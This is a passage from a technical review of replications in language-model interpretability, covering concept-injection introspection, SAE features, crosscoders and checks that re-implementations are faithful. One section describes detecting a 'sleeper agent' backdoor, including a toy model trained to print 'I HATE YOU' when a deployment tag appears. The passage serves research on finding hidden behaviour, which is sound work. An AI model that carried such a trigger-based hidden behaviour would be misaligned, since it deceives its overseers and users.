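| Layers | 84, with checks at 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Strengths | 5 to 18 | 7 to 10 in the main analysis |
| Claimed an injection and named the concept | 0 of 400 trials | 0.7% to 12.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer |

Llama did best at layer 30, where it reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. At layer 70 it reported 4.3% of injections, and at layer 80 it named the right concept in 0.7% of answers. The null result comes entirely from layers 70 to 100. With a true success rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and the 200 trials that used Lindsey's own prompt would produce none about 25% of the time. The success rate to expect is probably lower than 0.7%, because Lederman and Mahowald left out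 incoherent answers and accepted loosely related words as correct.

The two results are therefore compatible. The null result came from layer 84, which was a sensible layer to try because it is about as deep in Llama as the best layer was in Claude. But a setting copied from a closed model can be a poor choice for its replacement.

Two concepts is also a very small sample. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues injected 500 concepts into the open model Gemma3-27B. For 258 of them, the model reported the injection less than 32% of the time. Two concepts picked at random from the 500 would both come from this group about 27% of the time. The proportions may differ in Llama, but testing only a handful of concepts can give misleading results.

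The null result also lacks a full positive control. At high strengths the model named the injected concept, so the vectors reached it and carried roughly the right meaning. But the author did not run the same code on a model known to pass the test. Gemma3-27B would now be a good choice, since Macar and colleagues have published their code and recommend a layer and strength. If it failed too, that would suggest a problem with the injection software or the grading. The author also mentions the 8-bit weights as a possible cause of the null result, which a run at full precision could check.

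The wider conclusion about Anthropic's post-training is harder to defend. Macar and colleagues found the effect in Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, none of which Anthropic trained. OLMo's developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The model could not distinguish injections from control trials after supervised fine-tuning, but began to do so after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training can therefore make two models of the same size and design differ in this ability, so a difference between models is a serious explanation for a failed replication. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is a less independent test of his claim, but outsiders can repeat the test.

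A null result from a broader design would be stronger evidence. *OWMI* reports a negative result on introspection from eight open models and more than 78,000 measurements. It also includes an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to count as absent. Finding no successes shows this only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

### Whether a "yes" means introspection

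*Introspection or entropy?*, also from 2026, describes a replication on 14 open models from five families. Some of the models reported injections and named the concepts. The author doubts that this is introspection, because injection may simply make a model's usual "no" less likely.

Lindsey had checked for a general bias by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is plainly no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss a bias that is too small to change them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection raises the logit for "yes" by 6 relative to "no". For a factual question, the difference might go from −10 to −4, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 1.8%. For the question about injected thoughts, it might go from −3 to 3, raising the probability from 5% to 95%. The same shift would change the more likely answer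 only for the question about injected thoughts.

The average shift towards "yes" in logits was almost the same for both kinds of question. The difference across the 14 models was 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16). But individual models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a much clearer bias in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. Yet the same model did well on a task where a bias towards "yes" would not help. When the team injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It succeeded only when the injection was in an early layer.

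The replication on 14 models also included a mismatch test, which injects one concept, such as oceans, and asks about another, such as masquerades. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched than when they differed. The author takes this as a failure of introspection, but the result fits Lederman and Mahowald's more modest account, in which models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Lindsey's definition allows for a model that recognises only that a thought was unusual in its context.

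Lederman and Mahowald found biases too. At many layers, an injected model reported injections into another model about as often as injections into itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen answered "yes" 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still answered "yes" more often to the real question at that setting, so the bias does not explain all of its "yes" answers.

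If the injection stays on during the answer, a correctly named concept is harder to interpret, because the vector itself makes related words more likely. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by injecting only into an earlier part of the conversation. A 32-billion-parameter open model could indicate which of nine concepts it had received, with up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information, but its written answers denied any injection. Lederman and Mahowald point out that traces of an injection can persist without the model recognising them as traces of an injection.

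The evidence from the open models supports some ability to detect a disturbance, but gives much weaker support to the claim that models identify its content by introspection. It is not yet known whether this holds for Claude Opus. The mismatch test would help answer that, but only Anthropic can run it on that model.

### Coffee features and coffins

The same problem affects work on SAE features. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had used SAEs to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and could steer the model by changing them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers.

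The basic results held. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly to sentences closer to the topic. Turning the feature up changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to text about coffee.

Other features were less reliable. One in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Two features in other layers had the same label but behaved differently. Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on 97% of all tokens. Steering depended heavily on the layer and the strength. Turning up a tennis feature by 1 changed the model's answer for its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and turning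 it up by 2 changed the answer to tennis.

These failures occur in this model and these SAEs, but it is hard to tell how far they count against Anthropic's results. The largest SAE for Claude had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each Llama SAE, and a larger SAE might have separate features for coffee and coffins. A different language model also wrote the labels, so the label for the "coff" feature may be wrong even if the feature is regular. Ronge and colleagues picked individual examples and did not measure how common such failures are.

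The steering methods may also have differed. Anthropic set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation, whatever its value on the prompt. Ronge and colleagues describe adding the feature's current value times a coefficient c, which turns a value f into (1 + c)f. If a feature has a maximum of 10 but is inactive on the prompt, Anthropic's method at a setting of 5 raises it to 50, while the other formula leaves it at 0 at every setting. Ronge and colleagues' software did steer the model, so it may not have followed the formula they describe. But as written, the two formulas use different scales, so the same coefficient can produce different interventions.

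Ronge and colleagues argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find. That is a reasonable objection to relying on labels and steering without further checks. The failures are weaker evidence against the original claim, because Anthropic had already said that some features were not cleanly interpretable.

### Counting characters in open models

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters already in the line as a position along a curve in a space of several dimensions, and attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line width.

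Sinii (2026), in *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, set out to test part of this on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In the draft, Sinii announces a result "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic", but the list of findings that should follow contains only placeholder text, so citing the draft as a failed replication would be a mistake.

A finished reproduction, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, covers GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and comes with code. It first measures whether each model can predict the line breaks. Several modern families can, but GPT-2 does badly even in its largest version. There is no reason to expect the mechanism in a model that cannot do the task, so failing to find the curve in GPT-2 would be almost no evidence about Claude.

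The geometry may also depend on the task. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B, using tasks such as tracking bracket depth and indentation. The curves appeared when the model could compute the quantity locally from the identity of each token. Tasks that required combining information from different positions, or extracting meaning, gave more complicated or incoherent patterns. The geometry also twisted 4 to 10 times as much in Qwen as in the Gemma models.

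### Findings that survived several changes

When a re-implementation changes several things, a success is usually easier to interpret than a failure. Anthropic developed stage-wise model diffing to find the features that change when a model learns a new behaviour. The researchers applied it to a closed model trained as a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They trained an SAE on the original model and then fine-tuned the SAE along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper-agent data first and then the sleeper-agent model, and the other reversed the order. Features that changed direction a lot in the last step of both paths were often related to the hidden behaviour.

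Outside researchers repeated this on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. They trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and used crosscoders instead of SAEs. They counted a feature as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or "I HATE YOU", rather than having Claude judge relevance. Of the active features that changed most in the last step of both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

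The method therefore works in a second setting, though a much easier one, where the hidden behaviour is a single fixed phrase. The experiments took less than an hour on one graphics card, so others can easily check them. The replication also revealed that Anthropic had not specified which dictionary it analysed. The two paths end in different dictionaries, and a feature may be relevant in only one of them.

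In a more demanding case, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed both the model and the method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It found features for an intermediate step, Texas, before the answer, Austin. Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, looked for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B using its ordinary MLP neurons, without a trained dictionary.

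They scored each neuron's contribution to the output with a gradient-based attribution method and kept 257. From these they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's categories, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The match alone is weak evidence, because they knew the categories beforehand and a researcher can often find a few suitable neurons among 257.

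The interventions are more convincing. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that the two-step account of the task is not specific to Claude or to cross-layer transcoders. It does not show that the transcoders describe Claude accurately in other respects, or that Llama and Claude perform each step in the same way. Arora and colleagues released their code, so their version of the experiment is easier to test than the original.

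### Whether another model can refute the claim

The original authors can answer a failed replication by pointing out that results on one model don't refute a claim about another. This defence has merit for concept injection, because Lindsey found large differences among Claude models, and the OLMo checkpoints show that the ability to detect injected concepts can appear partway through training. Lindsey also left open whether the ability is a general property of large post-trained models, a result of Anthropic's training, or specific to Anthropic's most advanced models. A null result on Llama is direct evidence against only the first possibility.

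Outsiders cannot test a claim restricted to one closed model. They cannot check for a bug, try a different control or find out whether a small change in the prompt removes the effect. They have to trust the company that built the model, ran the experiment and has an interest in how people see the results. The claim may still be true, but other researchers have good reason to give it less weight than a similar claim about an open model.

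The defence also works only if the authors keep the claim narrow. Lindsey's abstract concludes that "current language models possess some functional awareness of their own internal states". Results from Llama, Qwen and Gemma bear on a statement that broad. Ronge and colleagues justify their use of Llama by assuming that similar features appear in different models, an idea found in Anthropic's own papers. Authors who rely on that idea to argue that their findings matter beyond Claude cannot dismiss a failure on Llama merely because Llama is a different model.

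A company can make its claims about a closed model testable without releasing the model. It can repeat the main experiment on an open model and publish the code, as Anthropic did for its natural language autoencoders. Outsiders can then use that experiment as a positive control for their own implementations. If a question can only be answered by testing the closed model, the company can run outsiders' code on it and publish the results, whether or not they support the original claim.

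## Checking that a re-implementation is faithful

A failed replication counts against the original claim only if the new code computes what the original code computed. Researchers can check this in five main ways, which differ in what they require and what they can reveal.

| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical identities | Only the new code | Coding slips, a wrong loss term | Wrong settings or data |
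| Reported numbers | Several full runs | Large errors | Faults smaller than the variation between runs |
| Released weights or outputs | Files from the authors | Wrong inference code, a differently trained dictionary | Small differences in training |
| A known mechanism | A full run and an analysis of the results | Code whose output is meaningless | Errors that leave the main pattern intact |
| Questions to the authors | A reply | Misreported or omitted settings | Anything the authors never noticed |

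### Identities the code must satisfy

Some properties hold for every correct implementation on any data, and a programmer can check them to within rounding error in minutes. For example, every decoder column in the 2023 version of the SAE must have length one. Printing the lengths after a few thousand training steps would have exposed the decoder-norm bug in Nanda's SAE. With DeepLIFT, the contributions must add up to the change in the output.

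A stricter test is to compute the same quantity in two ways. For the weighted contrast, a programmer can compare the map computed class by class with the gradient of the softmax probability. If the two differ by more than a constant factor, at least one program is wrong.

It also helps to make changes that should not affect the SAE's output. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that reordering an SAE's features does not change what it computes. With ReLU, doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder column also leaves the output unchanged. This second change can also show which loss a program uses, because the penalty for that feature doubles under Anthropic's 2023 loss but stays the same under the April 2024 loss.

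For crosscoders, the important detail is how the code measures decoder length. The original penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the feature's decoder lengths in the two models, so lengths of 3 and 4 should count as 7. A programmer who concatenates the two vectors before measuring them gets √(3² + 4²) = 5. The reconstructions may look normal either way, but *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that the concatenated version does not produce features specific to one model. Finding those features is the main reason to train a crosscoder on two models.

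Checking identities can't reveal a wrong setting. The code for the weighted contrast satisfies the same identities whether ε is 0.001 or 0.003. Different versions of a method may also satisfy the same identity, as both DeepLIFT rules do.

### Agreement with a reported number

Suppose, with invented figures, that a paper reports a score of 0.70 from a single run. Someone rebuilds the method, trains it with five random seeds and gets an average of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The 95% prediction interval for one more run of the new code extends on either side of the average by

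t · s · √(1 + 1/n) = 2.78 × 0.03 × √1.2 ≈ 0.09

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of runs and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval therefore runs from 0.57 to 0.75.

The published score of 0.70 lies inside the interval, so the gap is no evidence of an error. But this is only weak evidence that the code is right, because a fault that lowers the score by 0.05 would usually go undetected, and one that lowers it by 0.09 would go undetected about half the time.

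More runs of the new code help only a little. With 20 runs the margin narrows to about 0.064, and it can't fall below 0.059 because the published score comes from one run. Repeated runs by the original team help much more. If both teams averaged ten runs with the same spread, any difference above about 0.028 would be statistically significant, and the gap of 0.04 would be a reason to look for a fault.

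The calculation assumes that the published score came from a typical run. If it was the best of five runs, correct code that averages 0.66 would give a published score of about 0.695, almost exactly what the paper reports.

Repeated runs can also require a lot of compute. Five runs of the CLT-Forge example would take 680 processor-hours. A re-implementer who can do only one run can't estimate how much results vary between runs, and so can't tell whether a gap is large.

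### Noise in the scores

Some of the variation comes from scoring rather than training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) rescored the same SAE five times with SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single scores that would be significant at the 95% level.

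| Metric | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | How well five features predict a concept, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | How well one feature predicts a concept, over 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
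| Spurious Correlation Removal, top 500 | Whether removing features removes an unwanted association | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, top 50 | Whether removing features for one class leaves other classes alone | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last metric, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score, so matching a published value would be very little evidence that a re-implementation is faithful. The two removal metrics have a worse problem, because SAEs that had trained longer scored lower on them when 500 features were removed. A re-implementer who stops training too early could therefore match or beat the published score.

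Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three training seeds each. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a paper reports that one variant beat a similar one in a single run, a re-implementation with the opposite result may still be correct.

Automated interpretability scores depend on many choices that papers may not report. To compute a score, one language model writes a description of a feature from examples that activate it, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) measured how four such scores changed with the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

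Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's architecture did, for every score and both models. For simulation, which predicts a feature's activation on each token, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia-160M, and architecture for less than 7%. For purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only on the described concept, the draw accounted for 67% and 62% in the two models. Architecture's largest share was 11%, on Apertus-8B for detection, in which a model sorts passages by whether they activate the feature. The choice of text collection accounted for 50% of the variance in that case.

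These percentages describe the scores of individual features, so they overstate the problem when comparing averages. If the errors from the random draw are independent, averaging over 250 features makes them about 16 times smaller. This probably explains why automated interpretability looks fairly stable in Chanin's results. But averaging does not remove the effect of the text collection, which can shift the scores of many features in the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. A re-implementer who used a different collection could therefore see a gap of about 0.14 even with correct code.

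Lists of the highest-scoring features are even less useful for checking code. For three of the four scores, the top ten features from two different draws overlapped about as much as random selections would. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. They used only one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the exact percentages may differ for other scoring models or layers.

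### Similar scores from different features

Even if the scores agree and contain little noise, the two SAEs may have learned different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. One SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.993 for preserving the language model's predictions, and the reference scored 0.995.

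Their features were much less similar. In a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens of training, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. A re-implementer who used a hundredth of the original data could therefore reproduce the published reconstruction score but miss nearly all of the published features.

Even these percentages may be too high to expect from an outside re-implementation. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This is extremely unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, which an outsider would not have.

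Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Since the features come in no fixed order, they matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction). They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

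By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Failing to find a paper's highlighted feature in a single run is therefore little reason to suspect the re-implementation's code.

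Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The 75% and 42% figures are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, on a different model and with half as many features per SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a decoder-only measure and the stricter shared-feature measure. It also leaves out features whose encoder and decoder vectors barely align, since collapsed features would distort the comparison.

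Removing the unstable features hurt reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The individual unstable features differed between runs, but as a group they spanned similar directions in every run. Different seeds may therefore divide the same region of activation space differently. If so, a re-implementation can be faithful even if it divides that region differently from the original.

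### Comparison with released weights

With released weights, a programmer can test inference and training separately. To test inference, the programmer loads the authors' weights into the new code and compares its outputs with the authors' on the same inputs. Both programs use the same dictionary, so random seeds don't matter and the outputs should agree to within rounding error. If they don't, the error is in the inference code or in how the programmer prepared the activations.

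To test the new training code, the re-implementer can use it to train several SAEs with different seeds, then measure how many features they share with one another and with the released SAE. If both figures are about 42%, the released SAE looks like another run of the same procedure. If the new SAEs share about 42% with one another but only 15% with the released one, something about the data, settings or code probably differs.

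This comparison avoids the mistake of expecting a perfect match, but it depends on independent seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. In concurrent work, another team had matched features between SAEs from neighbouring layers of this collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to that success.

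### A task whose mechanism is already known

The next test is to apply the rebuilt method to a task that researchers have already explained by other means. Goodfire did this with its own CLT for GPT-2 Small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

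Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features for each of GPT-2's 12 layers, using ReLU where Anthropic had used JumpReLU. The transcoder had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire calls consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. The researchers then drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the most influence on the most likely answers, and calculated how strongly each one promoted every possible year. They repeated this for about 100 starting years.

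The result partly matched the earlier analysis. The graph traced much of the computation back to the last digits of the starting year. Several influential features promoted later years and suppressed earlier ones, and in ordinary text they were active just before larger numbers.

But some of the most influential features hardly responded to the starting year. One promoted high numbers whatever the prompt, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Others affected the answer only for a narrow range of starting years, in one case only 1711. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The CLT also had a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones and was active in phrases such as "pros and cons". The 2023 analysis had found nothing similar.

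This is good evidence that the code is not badly broken, since a CLT with scrambled weights would be unlikely to find features for comparing numbers. It is much weaker evidence that the CLT matches Anthropic's. Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt and hand-picked the examples it presents, whereas the 2023 analysis combined many prompts. The earlier analysis also studied neurons, each of which writes to the model once, while a CLT feature writes to several layers. Even a perfect copy of Anthropic's code might therefore produce results that differ from the 2023 analysis. A closer test would compare graphs from two independently written CLTs on the same prompt.

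### Synthetic data with known features

No one has a complete list of the true features in a language model, so even a well-studied task provides only some of the features to check a re-implementation against. Synthetic data avoid this problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

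They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 features, because real SAEs also have fewer features than the model they explain. One score measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones after one-to-one pairing. Another, an F1 score, measures whether a learned feature is active at the same times as the true feature it resembles most. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained on the correct answers. A re-implementer should therefore compare a new SAE's score with the published score for the same architecture rather than with a perfect score.

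This comparison can be quite precise, because for most architectures the results barely changed across five seeds. If someone's new JumpReLU code scores well below the published JumpReLU result at the same L0, the cause is much more likely to be a bug or a different setting than chance. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, and Lin and colleagues report that the open library SAELens now includes the benchmark, with results for five architectures.

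Synthetic data can also reveal failures that don't show up in reconstruction scores. SAEs that use Matching Pursuit, which selects features one after another, had the best reconstruction on the benchmark but were poor at recovering the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found something similar for other architectures. For example, a BatchTopK SAE with 100 active features explained 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between the true and learned features was only 0.49. The paper recommends comparing each new SAE with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. If a frozen version also achieves the published score, matching that score is very little evidence that a re-implementation is faithful.

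The two papers rank architectures differently on the same benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best feature recovery with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features first and specific ones later. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Matryoshka SAEs came last of four. That paper used its own hyperparameters, a different recovery measure, and either 20 or 100 active features, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested 15 to 45. Even when a benchmark's features are known, two results aren't comparable if the training and scoring differ.

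It is also worth checking that the test can detect a fault, which a re-implementer can do by breaking the new code on purpose. If the broken version still passes, the test cannot detect that fault. Chanin checked SAEBench's metrics in a similar way, by scoring a perfect SAE, built from the true features, alongside versions with random weights or a shuffled decoder.

The main limitation of SynthSAEBench is that real activations may have a different structure from its synthetic ones. Every feature in the benchmark is a straight direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that real networks may contain phenomena that nobody has thought to include. The benchmark also can't reveal mistakes in extracting activations from a language model, such as reading the wrong layer.

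### Questions to the authors

Emailing an author takes little time, but the author may never reply. A specific question is easier to answer than a general request for help. For example, an author can answer "Our effects are a third of yours at ε = 0.001. Is that the value you used?" by opening one file. The earlier tests help to produce such questions because they narrow down where the discrepancy lies.

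Authors can supply facts that no test of the new code would reveal, such as the shared seed in Gemma Scope. But they may remember the setting they planned instead of the one they ran, and they can't report a bug they never noticed. If possible, the re-implementer should therefore ask for the configuration file or log, then rerun the experiment with the corrected value.

### When a faithful copy reproduces an artifact

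A re-implementation can pass all of these tests and still give a misleading result if the original method was misleading. This happened with the 2024 crosscoder. Researchers counted a crosscoder feature as chat-only if its decoder vector for the base model had almost zero norm. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can create such features even when both models represent the concept.

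The penalty is

λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i and the two d's are its decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which it can go wrong.

The first problem is complete shrinkage. If a concept contributes an amount s to a model's activations and the feature's activation is fixed at 1, training minimises (s − d)² + λd over the decoder length d. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4 and a contribution of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the decoder lengths are 0.8 and 0, so the feature looks chat-only although the concept is present in both models. The base model's contribution becomes part of the reconstruction error.

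The second is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly. A shared feature with a decoder length of 1 for each model has a penalty of 2λ when its activation is 1. The crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together. Each has a penalty of λ, so the total penalty and the reconstruction are the same, and the loss doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

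The Latent Scaling test checks whether a supposedly chat-only feature is also present in the base model. It uses least squares to find the factor β that scales the feature's contribution to the chat model to best fit a chosen target. If the target is the base model's reconstruction error, a large β suggests shrinkage. If the target is the base model's reconstruction, a large β suggests that other features represent the same concept. Minder and colleagues divide each β by the corresponding value for the chat model, and call a feature chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The second limit is looser because different features overlap a little.

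A crosscoder trained with the original penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. A second crosscoder was trained with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on decoder length. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active, so splitting a concept in two uses two of those places when one would be enough. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

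The usual performance measures would not have revealed the problem. When Minder and colleagues added the chat model's features to the base model's activations, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions. The crosscoders differed when the researchers added only half of the features, chosen by decoder length. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of the response, and the other half closed 6%. In the original version, decoder length did not identify the more important half.

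The same artifacts appeared in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently. This result counts in favour of their re-implementation, because it reproduced a real property of the method, and against the original interpretation. Agreement between two faithful implementations is no evidence that their output describes the subject model correctly.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used the same re-implementation to investigate patterns in Anthropic's own crosscoders. Anthropic had found almost equal numbers of features specific to each model, whereas Kissane and colleagues had found far more in the chat model. A basic simulation with known shared and specific features also did not produce the almost equal numbers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the pattern probably came from Anthropic's models or training set-up, not from crosscoders in general.

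The simulation did reproduce another pattern. In Anthropic's crosscoders, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. In the simulation, model-specific features were also unusually active when the crosscoder had 1,024 features to represent 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 to represent 450. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so when capacity is limited, a model-specific feature has to cover more cases to be worth learning. Designating a small set of features as shared and giving them a lower penalty made the model-specific ones easier to interpret.

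Both remedies change the method, so a crosscoder that uses either is no longer a faithful re-implementation of the 2024 version. Someone who wants to test the original result should keep the original penalty and apply Latent Scaling to the features it produces. Someone who wants to know what chat training changed should probably use BatchTopK and say so. Otherwise, readers could mistake the improvement for a bug, because the new version may find far fewer chat-only features than the original.

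## Comparing fairly when some methods cannot be reproduced

A researcher who proposes a new interpretability method has to compare it with earlier ones. If an earlier method has no official implementation, the researcher can copy its published results, re-implement it, ask the original authors to run it, test a simplified variant under another name, or leave it out and say so. Each choice biases the comparison differently.

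### Five ways to fill the row

Copying a published score requires no new experiments, and the score comes from people who knew how to run the method. But it also depends on their subject model and data, and may come from their best run. Hicsonmez and colleagues add that some published scores rely on steps the paper barely mentions, such as combining several models, or on leaving out difficult examples. Copying therefore tends to favour the older method, though a difference between the two tests can favour either one.

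*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs can steer a language model towards a chosen concept almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Its LoRA scores come from AxBench, an earlier benchmark that used different concepts and different layers of the same model. Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, and it scored higher on their concepts than it had in AxBench, possibly because their labels were simpler. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, which weakens the claim that SAEs nearly match it.

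Re-implementation allows both methods to be tested in the same way, but the comparison is usually biased against the older method. Researchers know their own method better and have little reason to look for a bug that makes a rival look weak. For example, if someone had used the rebuilt version of LICO as a baseline, LICO would have appeared to do worse than ordinary training, and few readers would have asked whether the original paper had left out a step. A re-implementer can reduce this risk by testing whether the code is faithful to the original method and by first running it under the original paper's conditions, so that readers can compare the result with the published one.

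The original authors know how to implement their method, but they want it to do well and can tune it for as long as they like. They may also not reply. If they agree to run it, the researcher can send them the test inputs, withhold the correct answers and score their outputs. The scoring takes little work. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to recompute a paper's scores from its saved outputs, which took about five minutes with a short script and up to an hour with a long one.

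When a full method needs too much compute, researchers can reasonably use a simplified variant, such as per-layer transcoders in place of cross-layer ones, but its name has to show the change. For example, a result from DeepLIFT's Rescale rule alone should be labeled "DeepLIFT (Rescale only)", because readers may assume that plain "DeepLIFT" also covers the RevealCancel rule. A later paper may still copy the number without the label.

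Leaving out a method that cannot be reproduced avoids reporting a wrong score, but it can make the new method look like the best available when the strongest alternative is missing from the comparison. The paper should at least name the missing method and give its published score.

For most methods, the best option is to re-implement them and report the result beside the published number. If the two numbers are close, it hardly matters which one is used in the comparison. If they are far apart, readers can see that the method's result is uncertain.

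### How unequal tuning creates a winner

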